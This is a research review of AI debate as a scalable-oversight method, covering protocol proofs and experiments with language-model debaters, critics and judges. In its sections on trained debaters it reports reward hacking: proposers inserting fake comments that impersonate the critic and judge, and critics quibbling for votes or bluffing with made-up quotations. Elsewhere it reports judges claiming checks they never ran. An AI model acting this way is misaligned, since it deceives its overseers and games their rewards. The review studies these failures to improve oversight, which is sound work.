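In prover-estimator debate, the critic no longer has to say where the flaw is. The proposer (the "prover") breaks its claim into parts, and the critic (the "estimator") states how likely each part is to be true, accounting for how the parts depend on each other. The proposer then chooses one part to continue with and bets on whether the critic's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until a part is simple enough for a human to judge.

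In the earlier example of the ten intervals, the critic knows that exactly one claim is false but not which one. It can consistently give each claim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. If the proposer picks a claim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. The proposer therefore makes nothing on average, and the critic has answered the argument without finding the flaw.

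The proposer can also earn reward when the critic's estimates contradict each other. The reward in each round is:

reward = stake × a × (m − p)

Here p is the critic's earlier probability for the current claim. The protocol samples answers for the parts from the critic's new probabilities, and m is 1 if those answers support the claim and 0 if they do not. The proposer's bet, a, is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for no bet. Suppose the critic first gives a true claim a probability of 0.5. After seeing two supporting points, both of which the claim needs, it treats them as independent and gives each a probability of 0.9. Together these imply a probability of 0.81 for the claim, so a proposer that bet on "too low" earns 0.31 times the stake on average. The rewards are zero-sum, and in the last round human judgment replaces m.

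A dishonest critic could misuse the same method. Even if all ten claims were true, it could give each one 90% and the whole argument zero. The honest proposer would then win only 0.1 by challenging any one claim, although the critic was completely wrong about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If the conclusion needs all ten of its parts, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each part could make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If it needs only a majority and two thirds of the parts support it, ρ is about 4 however many parts there are. The stakes are multiplied by ρ each round, so that catching the critic's error late outweighs earlier losses.

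Under the protocol, an honest proposer can win only if it can find a stable argument and knows the correct answer to every part that might come up, whereas the critic can avoid losing to a false argument even if that argument is unstable. The protocol will therefore reject some true claims. In software, for instance, the proposer would do better to offer many overlapping tests than one chain of reasoning in which every step must be correct.

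The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions. If the argument has d levels, an honest proposer's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question. Against a suitable critic, a proposer that answers a share s of questions correctly has an expected reward of at most s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin that shrinks as the critic gets more compute. With ρ = 4, three levels and a final stake of 1, the honest proposer's expected reward is at least 1/256, or 0.0039. A proposer that is right 80% of the time gets at most 0.0031 plus the margin. Training could detect this difference, but only over many debates.

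The computation the critic needs also rises steeply with the number of parts per level, q. The bound in the proof contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten parts. The protocol is therefore practical only if each claim has few parts.

The paper's first preprint contained an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one part is true given the answers to others. A July 2026 revision instead uses the separate probability of each part, as described above. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol.

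### Letting the critic object to a delicate argument

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep the stability requirement but no longer need the critic's probabilities. The debate has these moves at each level:

1. The proposer breaks its claim into parts and says whether each part is true. If its answers do not imply the claim, it loses immediately.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the parts. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses.
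3. Otherwise, the critic chooses one part at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The debate continues with that part until a person can judge it directly.

In the main example, an AI agent doing social science research claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 relevant papers, so the claim needs 50, and the proposer says that 66 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the proposer's 66 entries are false. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, just over 1/4, of finding a false entry. Ten independent checks would find at least one at least 94% of the time.

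If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false entry could reverse the conclusion. One random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that entry, and the critic would have to check all 50 papers to be certain. Under the new protocol, the critic can object that the claim is too sensitive to errors in individual entries, and it wins without checking any of them.

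Li and colleagues measure this delicacy with fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, the critic gives each part i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that every set of parts that could reverse the conclusion by being wrong together has a total weight of at least 1. The critic uses the weights with the smallest possible sum, and that sum is the sensitivity, ρ. The critic then chooses part i with probability t_i/ρ, which gives at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false part whenever the conclusion is false.

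With 66 supporting papers, reversing the majority takes at least 17 errors among them. The critic can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, any one error is enough, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

The difference grows when each part has parts of its own. If the argument has three levels, each like the first case, the critic follows a false answer all the way down with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64, while the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom.

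| Papers said to support the claim | Sensitivity | Lowest chance that one check finds a false entry | Lowest chance over three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 3.9, below the limit of 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |

The judge therefore learns little from one debate, since a dishonest proposer may win 63 times out of 64. But an honest proposer with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss proves that the proposer is dishonest or lacks such an argument. Running the debate 293 times would expose a false claim with 99% probability, and a person would have to judge 293 questions instead of nearly a million.

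An obfuscated argument no longer defeats the critic, because the critic only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the argument's parts, not which of them are false. The factoring argument depends on all ten intervals being free of factors, so it fails the sensitivity check if the limit is below ten.

The same check would reject a correct mathematical proof broken into many steps, all of which must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling such arguments with proofs that a computer program can verify, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A proposer can also design its argument to tolerate some error, for example by putting a question that depends on human opinion to several people and using the majority answer.

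### Honesty that works against any opponent

The two protocols accept the same kinds of argument but differ in what they guarantee the debaters. In the sensitivity-based protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. A critic that runs the prescribed random checks does not need to know anything about the proposer's habits.

Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that will do best after the other player, the follower, chooses its best response. The proposer is the leader, so the critic's probabilities may depend on how this proposer behaves. For example, if the proposer usually hides its errors in code that handles dates, the critic can learn to give lower probabilities to claims about dates, but it has to adapt if the proposer starts hiding them in code that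 handles currencies.

When training the models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always faces a critic that has caught up with it. Li and colleagues expect a dominant strategy to make training more stable. Neither paper reports an experiment that trains language models this way.

The newer protocol's guarantee also holds for each individual question. Prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average, so a trained proposer could still get away with a wrong answer on a small share of questions. The difference matters to someone who needs to know whether a particular contract is safe to sign.

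Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. If each of the argument's d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the critic and judge together must consult human judgment at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d times to keep the error rate at e or below. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, that is 58 consultations. The result assumes that the debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking questions and seeing the answers, so a better protocol would need some other knowledge of how people reach their judgments.

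An argument may not need a critic if its answer would stay the same after a small fraction of the human judgments behind it changed. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They design methods in which a single model proves its answer to a checker. One of these methods lets the checker test only a sample of the judgments behind such an answer. They also cite a proof that no efficient single-model method can work for every computation. If the answer depends on every judgment being right, the checker may have to verify them all.

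Their method requires a precise description of the whole computation before it begins, whereas the debaters in Li and colleagues' protocol can break down a claim as they go. A designer who can specify every step in advance may therefore not need the second model, but open-ended work, such as a research project, can seldom be specified that way.

### How little the judge has to read

Human attention is often the scarcest resource in a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

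The judge can provably decide every question in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The same holds for PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class where the judge also receives advice that is fixed for each question length. The judge cannot decide any question outside PSPACE/poly with so little reading.

The method is a form of cross-examination. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates.

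The same technique can shorten other debates. If the judge would normally need a long calculation to reach a verdict, the proposer can do that calculation for the judge, and the critic can point to a mistake in it. The judge then checks only the step the critic disputes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit question, which is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit. Larger circuits can require more, and the method above takes about 43 bits for a circuit of a trillion gates. A judge that picks bits at random and accepts some risk of error cannot do much better, because it still needs at least log₂(n) − 3 bits for an n-bit question.

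These figures do not translate directly into human working time. A person who reads three bits about a logic gate can apply a fixed rule, but judging one sentence of a contract requires understanding what it means. The debaters may also have to do a great deal of work to keep the judge's task small. The theorem assumes that they have unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether more realistic debaters could reduce the judge's work as much.

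### What the proofs assume about the judge

All of these results assume that the judge answers the last, simplest question correctly. In the 2018 argument and the work on query complexity, the judge is a program that always follows its rules. In prover-estimator debate and the sensitivity-based protocol, human judgment defines the correct answer at the lowest level, so it cannot be wrong there. Doubly-efficient debate lets individual answers vary but treats their average as correct. Its 2023 paper leaves open what happens if human judgment is wrong about some questions.

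The proofs also assume that an honest debater can predict the judge. The proposer has to know how a person would answer the final question in order to choose an argument that will survive to the last step. If the judge is a language model, a debater may not know how it would answer, since nobody can write down the rules the model follows.

Even rare random errors can weaken the guarantees. Suppose the judge gets 2% of the final questions wrong in the three-level argument, where the critic catches a false claim once in 64 debates. An honest proposer then loses 2% of its debates, and a dishonest one may lose only about 3.5%. If the designer rejected any claim that lost even one of 293 debates, an honest proposer's claim would be rejected more than 99% of the time.

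The designer would instead have to compare how often proposers lose, and telling these two rates apart reliably would take more than a thousand debates. As with repeated hearings, this works only if the judge's errors are random rather than systematic.

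## Whether rebuttal helps when the debaters are not trained on the verdict

The proofs describe debaters who play as well as the rules allow. In most experiments so far, researchers have instead asked people or ordinary language models to argue for an answer, without training them to win. Under those conditions, extra rounds of argument have rarely improved the judge's verdicts.

### Early tests with one, two and three rounds

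Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran two tests in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, each side made one argument. *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* added a second turn, in which each side could respond to the other's argument. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. However, these judges could skim the text themselves.

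In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues used language models in every role. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets, covering reading, maths, logic, science and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, who defended opposite answers in speeches of up to 150 words. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. A standard debate had three rounds of simultaneous speeches.

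Neither cutting the debate from three rounds to one nor switching to sequential turns had a significant effect on accuracy. Sequential turns gave the second speaker the last word, but Kenton and colleagues concluded that this asymmetry was unimportant. However, they balanced which debater had the right answer, so average accuracy can hide a last-mover advantage. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks last and 60% when the dishonest one does. The average is 70%, which may be exactly what simultaneous turns would give. Detecting the advantage requires reporting the two cases separately.

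The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from extra rounds. An accuracy of about 70%, measured on 128 questions, has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. Pooling several sets of questions narrows the margin but doesn't remove it.

The transcripts suggest one reason why more rounds did not help. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often already pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, so another rebuttal would have repeated a point that the judge had read and failed to use. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and in six of those the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had picked the reading that suited its answer.

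### Five pairs of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues ran the most detailed test of rebuttal without training, using newer models and tasks where the judge could see everything. The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, and the logic tasks were the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each debate:

1. The proposer wrote an answer.
2. The critic read it and said whether it agreed, with reasons.
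3. Both sides gave a speech at the same time, then did so once more.
4. The judge decided whether the answer was correct.

The critic could agree with the proposer, and the code prompts described the exchange as a collaborative review that both could win. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer gave two speeches defending its answer.

The table compares the macro-F1 of debate and consultancy. It also shows how well the critic and the unaided judge classified the proposer's answers, calculated from Elasky and colleagues' published error rates.

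| Task | Debater | Judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1 from the answer alone | Gain of debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.74 | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.4 points |
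| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.2 points |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. The results in the bottom two are compatible with no effect, but the experiment could not reliably detect gains smaller than about three to five points.

Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, for example, wrong acceptances fell from 18.3% of all verdicts under consultancy to 8.3% under debate, while wrong rejections stayed below 1%. In a preliminary test on code, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not help. Two consultants who answered independently gave the larger Qwen judge no significant improvement over one and lowered the smaller judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

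Debate's gain over consultancy on code depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace an example itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed this and similar advice, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did better under consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Debate scored about the same with either prompt, so about half of the original gain came from the first prompt lowering the consultancy score. The smaller figure is the safer estimate for this pair. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt.

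### Why the critique helped only some judges

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the unaided judge does, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The table supports the condition about the critic. The critic's macro-F1 was 12 to 19 points above the judge's where debate helped, and level with the judge's or lower where it did not. Being better at checking answers than at producing them was not enough to make a debater's critiques useful, since this was true of the debater in all five pairs, including those where debate did not help.

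Another test on code fits the same explanation. Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen debates to a stronger judge, the same 122B model that had played the debaters. From the answer alone, this judge had a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the weaker judge, and debate's gain over consultancy shrank to 3.3 points. With the simpler prompt as well, the gain fell to 1.9 points and was not statistically significant.

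To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the verdict was right. It counted a judge as verifying if the judge did work of its own, such as tracing the code or deriving the rule behind a puzzle. The table shows how often this happened:

| Debater and judge | Consultancy | Answer alone | Full debate | Answer and critique only |
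|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

The judges in the bottom two rows checked less once a critic had spoken. They seem to have treated the critique as a replacement for their own work.

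In one success, the judge checked the critic's claim before rejecting a faulty program. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s, or to report that this was impossible. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the Qwen judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no error and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

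In one failure with gpt-oss, the program printed 4 for the input n = 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic named this input in its last speech but misreported what the program printed. The judge made a table of checks, and one row described a special case for n = 0 that the program did not contain. The judge then accepted the program with 99% confidence, although one short trace would have shown that the critic was right about this input.

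The evidence for the condition about checking is weaker than these cases suggest. No person has verified the labels that Claude Opus assigned, and for code the reviewer read only about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict. The gpt-oss judge also verified far less under debate than under consultancy, yet its verdicts were not visibly worse (macro-F1 went from 0.78 to 0.79). Both conditions hold in the same three pairs and fail in the same two, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough on its own.

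The 2024 experiments also provide contrary evidence. Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason before ruling either made no difference to their accuracy or lowered it. They suspected that weak judges preferred their own poor reasoning to the debaters' better reasoning. A judge may therefore need a certain level of ability to gain from checking, and Elasky and colleagues suggest such a threshold in their summary. Among their three code judges, the one that gained from debate was also the best at solving the problems alone, but three judges are too few to locate a threshold.

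### What the rebuttals changed

To isolate the effect of rebuttal, Elasky and colleagues also showed judges only the answer and the critique (the AB order). The full debate adds two speeches from each side. In the three pairs that gained from debate, judges reached the same verdict with the short and full versions on 94% to 99% of tasks, and the macro-F1 scores did not differ significantly.

The table shows every verdict that the extra speeches changed. The split between better and worse is a calculation from the published totals.

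| Debater and judge | Tasks | Verdicts changed | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 119 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 63 | 37 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 988 | 132 | 67 | 65 |

The rebuttals changed some verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, but barely changed its overall error rate. Wrong rejections fell from 11.4% of verdicts to 7.5%, while wrong acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. With the proposer's reply included, the judge accepted more of the proposer's answers, both right and wrong. When verdicts serve as rewards, accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, so a designer could reasonably count this change as a loss.

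The additional speeches also cost money. Excluding the original answer, a full debate cost about 6 cents per task with the larger Qwen pair, compared with 2 cents for the short version. The figures were 49 and 13 cents with Gemini, and $1.55 and 76 cents with Opus. For single verdicts on tasks like these, Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend an answer, one independent critique and a verdict.

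### How much the null result can rule out

In the full debate, the proposer could answer the critique in its first speech, and the critic could answer that speech in its second. But both sides gave their second speeches at the same time, so neither could answer the other's last speech. The experiment shows that two more rounds of simultaneous speeches added little. It doesn't compare AB with ABA or test a guaranteed rebuttal.

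There was also little for the proposer to rebut. Critics agreed with the proposer in 68% to 82% of debates, depending on the pair. A reply protects correct work only when the critic attacks it. On the logic puzzles, Gemini raised one false objection in 120 debates and Opus raised two in 119. In the short version, the Gemini judge rejected no correct answers and the Opus judge rejected one, so a perfect rebuttal could have saved only one correct answer across both sets.

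In one of these debates, the Opus critic claimed that the ninth row of the proposer's grid contained a 7, a colour that never appeared in the training examples. The row contained no 7. The proposer quoted the row again in its rebuttal, but the critic repeated the claim. A judge could settle this dispute by looking at the grid, so replies like this should be useful, but they were too rare to affect the totals.

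Code is a fairer test, because critics can more easily invent a plausible error in a program. The larger Qwen critic wrongly attacked about 34 correct programs. In the short version, its judge wrongly rejected 3.4% of programs, or about 33, so rebuttal could have helped. The share was still 3.4% after the extra speeches.

The number of tasks limits what the experiment could detect. Because both versions judge the same tasks, the appropriate comparison is McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks where the two verdicts differ. Let d be the share of verdicts that differ and e the net change in accuracy. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

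n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − e²)]² / e²

If rebuttal changes 3% of verdicts for the better and 1% for the worse, then 4% of verdicts differ (d = 0.04), accuracy rises by two points (e = 0.02), and n is about 780. Detecting a one-point improvement would require about 3,100 tasks.

The 120 logic puzzles fall far short of this. If 4% of their verdicts differed, that would be about five puzzles. Even if all five changed for the better, random changes would all go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which is above the 5% significance threshold. For Opus, four verdicts changed for the better and three for the worse, which is compatible with anything from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about five.

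The larger Qwen pair had 976 tasks, enough to detect a two-point effect. With rebuttal, results improved on 14 tasks and worsened on 22, a net loss of 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 2.0 to a gain of about 0.4. These rebuttals are therefore unlikely to help this pair substantially in this format. For the gpt-oss pair, the interval runs from a loss of about 0.5 points to a gain of about 2.7, so a small benefit remains possible.

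None of these debaters was trained on the verdicts. A critic trained on them may learn that late or unfounded accusations win, which would give the proposer far more to answer than these critics did. The 2026 training experiments with ABA are the relevant evidence on whether this happens.

### A check to run before using debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both of their conditions on a small set of tasks with known answers, taken from the kind of work the judge will face. A designer can extend their check to cover rebuttal:

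1. Have the judge classify a set of proposed answers without help, and have the critic classify the same answers. If the critic's macro-F1 is no higher, choose a different critic or leave debate out.
2. Run short debates in the AB order and read the verdicts. Look for a test that the judge carried out itself, such as an input it traced through the program.
3. Compare the short debate with a version that includes rebuttal, on the same tasks. Use the share of changed verdicts in a pilot to work out how many tasks the comparison needs.

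Reading verdicts is slow, and a judge can write a convincing table of checks that it never made, as gpt-oss did. Planted objections show more clearly whether a judge checks the critic's claims. The designer attaches a specific, true counterexample to each program with a known fault and a specific, false one to each sound program. A judge that checks will uphold most of the true counterexamples and reject most of the false ones, while one that relies on the critic's word will uphold both at similar rates.

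The first comparison can use fairly few tasks if the expected effect is large. Elasky and colleagues detected Gemini's 14-point gain from debate with 120 puzzles, although the 95% interval ran from 6 to 23 points. The rebuttal comparison needs many more tasks because the effect is much smaller.

The known answers must also be right, or a designer who runs the check might reject a good judge. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong under debate, but 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the benchmark. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, so a range from 1 to 10 January should contain ten dates, but the test counted only nine as correct. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge approved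 them, but they failed the test. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

The check should use the exact prompts planned for deployment. The simpler instructions that helped the Qwen judge under consultancy lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores by 2 to 7 points in all four formats. Part of that drop came from verdicts the software could not read, because the removed text had apparently helped the model format its replies.

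If the critic passes and the judge fails, Elasky and colleagues suggest changing what each has to write. The critic might be required to supply a counterexample or name the premise that would change the verdict, and the judge to identify the one check that would best distinguish the two accounts. They have not tested these changes.

### Letting the debaters settle the dispute

A designer can let the debaters change their minds instead of adding replies. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) adapts methods that human mediators use to help people reach agreement. Two models answer a question independently. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument and looks for the "crux", the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this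 for up to five turns, stopping once they agree. The judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

For example, two models might calculate different daily doses of a drug because one read a figure as milligrams per day and the other as milligrams per dose. In a debate, each would keep defending its total. In disagreement resolution, they would identify the unit as the crux and reread the question, and one could then correct itself.

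Jiang and colleagues tested disagreement resolution on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. Averaged over two pairs of models and two weak judges, accuracy was 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with a five-round debate in which neither side could change its answer. The gain averaged 21.3 percentage points when GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking discussed the questions, but only 4.3 points when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did.

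For GPT-4o and Claude, the study also compared three judges of different ability. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can get useful information from the conflict itself. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so the level of judge ability at which debate becomes the better choice could easily differ for other pairs.

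The study also included a baseline in which each model gave the judge five turns of argument without seeing what the other had written. Judges were right 57.0% of the time with these independent arguments, almost eight points more than with debate. Replying to each other seems to have made the models' arguments less useful to these judges. However, the judge's instructions also differed between the two formats, which may explain part of the difference.

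In disagreement resolution, the models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on which model changes its answer. GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, and in 36% of its moves it abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

On average, the better model of each pair answered 64.6% of the questions correctly by itself, slightly more than the judge did after disagreement resolution. But a designer may not know in advance which model is better. When Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time, disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in most of them the judge's accuracy was well above 50%.

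The method assumes that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn of "agreement traps", in which the models settle on the same wrong answer. To get faulty work accepted, a proposer only has to persuade the other model, since the judge will almost certainly accept an answer they agree on. A designer who doesn't trust the proposer would still need a critic with an incentive to object, which could examine the agreed answer before the judge accepts it.

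## Whether rebuttal helps when the debaters are trained on the verdict

The extra speeches that Elasky and colleagues tested changed few verdicts, but neither side had learned which arguments persuade the judge. A debater trained on the verdict repeats whatever has won before, so a speech that seldom changes the verdict at the start of training can still affect what both sides learn.

Suppose an untrained critic invents an error in 2% of its critiques of correct solutions, and a rebuttal would defeat every invented error. Adding the rebuttal then prevents wrong verdicts on at most 2% of correct solutions. Now suppose an invented error wins 60% of the judge's votes if nobody answers it, while an honest critique of a correct solution wins 10%. Training without rebuttals pushes the critic towards inventing an error every time. If a rebuttal cuts the invented error's share to 10% as well, the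 critic gains nothing by inventing errors. The rebuttal then prevents far more wrong verdicts than a test on untrained debaters would suggest.

### One model on both sides

The main evidence comes from 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote the solutions, critiques and rebuttals, with a different prompt for each role. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Half were used for training and half for validation. The debaters' rewards were calculated without the true answers.

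Each side's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes, so a critique that moves one vote earns the critic an extra 0.125, even if the proposer still wins easily. Critics learned to use this by quibbling over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These objections sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

Critiques and rebuttals also had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The prompt stated the limit, and the debater lost reward in proportion to the number of words over it. The limit did not apply to the solution or to the debaters' hidden reasoning.

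The training procedure explains how a rebuttal can influence the other turns. For each problem, the system:

1. picks one turn at random and generates the turns before it once;
2. writes several alternative versions of the chosen turn;
3. plays each version out to the end of the debate and collects the judge's votes;
4. updates the model on the chosen turn only.

When the chosen turn is a critique in an ABA debate, every version of it receives a rebuttal before the judge votes. A critique that is easy to refute therefore earns less than it would in AB. The drawback of the extra turn is that solutions are the chosen turn about a third of the time in ABA, compared with half in AB.

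### The gain from adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues compared AB with two kinds of training that had no critic. In one, the judge voted on the solution alone. In the other, the reward came from the true answers, which gives a rough ceiling for what a judge could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Turn order | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes | A | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes | AB | 74.7% |
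| True answers | A | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

That percentage is less certain than the two-point gain it is based on. The A figure combines three runs and the AB figure four, but the ceiling comes from one. The ceiling's 95% interval extends down to 75.85%, and at that value the same gain would close about 66% of the gap. The analysis gives a 99.87% probability that AB has the higher peak. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

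The researchers consider the period after the peak more important. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the MCC held up for much longer. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than the two-point difference suggests. However, debate took longer to reach the peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-sided training stable.

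One solution from late in the training without a critic shows the kind of wrong answer the judge was rewarding. In the problem, a boss places letters 1 to 9, in that order, on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would come next, counted only the possible sets of leftover letters from 1 to 7, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are done. Each set of k leftover older letters therefore allows k + 2 orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

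The proposer had also written comments into its solution in the voices of an imaginary critic, who could find no flaws, and an imaginary judge, who called the logic clean. The real judge accepted 128. About 90% of solutions contained impersonations of the judge or the critic by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. During training, the judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

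These tricks did not appear in the late AB solutions, although the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one AB debate, the proposer gave a minimum of about 15.86 instead of about 15.97 because it used a boundary value that no three positive numbers could reach. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge checked the claim before rejecting the answer. In another, the critic claimed that a correct solution was contradictory, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the claim. A rebuttal has little to correct when the judge checks claims this thoroughly.

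### When the rebuttal helped

Kenton and colleagues found no advantage for ABA over AB in preliminary runs with this judge. They then used the weakened judge from the debate about x^y = y^x, with its reasoning switched off and its replies kept under fifty words, and the rebuttal became useful:

| Judge | A | AB | ABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | MCC falls steadily, and accuracy falls after its peak | MCC stays stable for much longer, and accuracy stays near its peak | No advantage over AB in preliminary runs |
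| Weakened | Lowest accuracy and least stable MCC | Better than A, but much less stable than the standard judge with AB | Highest accuracy and most stable MCC of the three |

With ABA, the weakened judge produced nearly the same validation accuracy as the standard judge with AB. Its MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast the MCC falls may matter more than its level, although a low MCC also slows learning.

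A developer could therefore treat a rebuttal as a partial substitute for a better judge. But the evidence for the weakened judge consists of training curves, without the uncertainty estimates given for the main comparison. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of answering the critic, because ABA gives the judge a third speech as well as instructions to ignore who spoke last and to be sceptical of the proposer's defence. A useful control would replace the rebuttal with an extra speech by a proposer that had not seen the critique.

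### What the debaters learned to say

When the judge was weakened and no reply followed, the critic relied mostly on bluffing in its rebuttals, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes.

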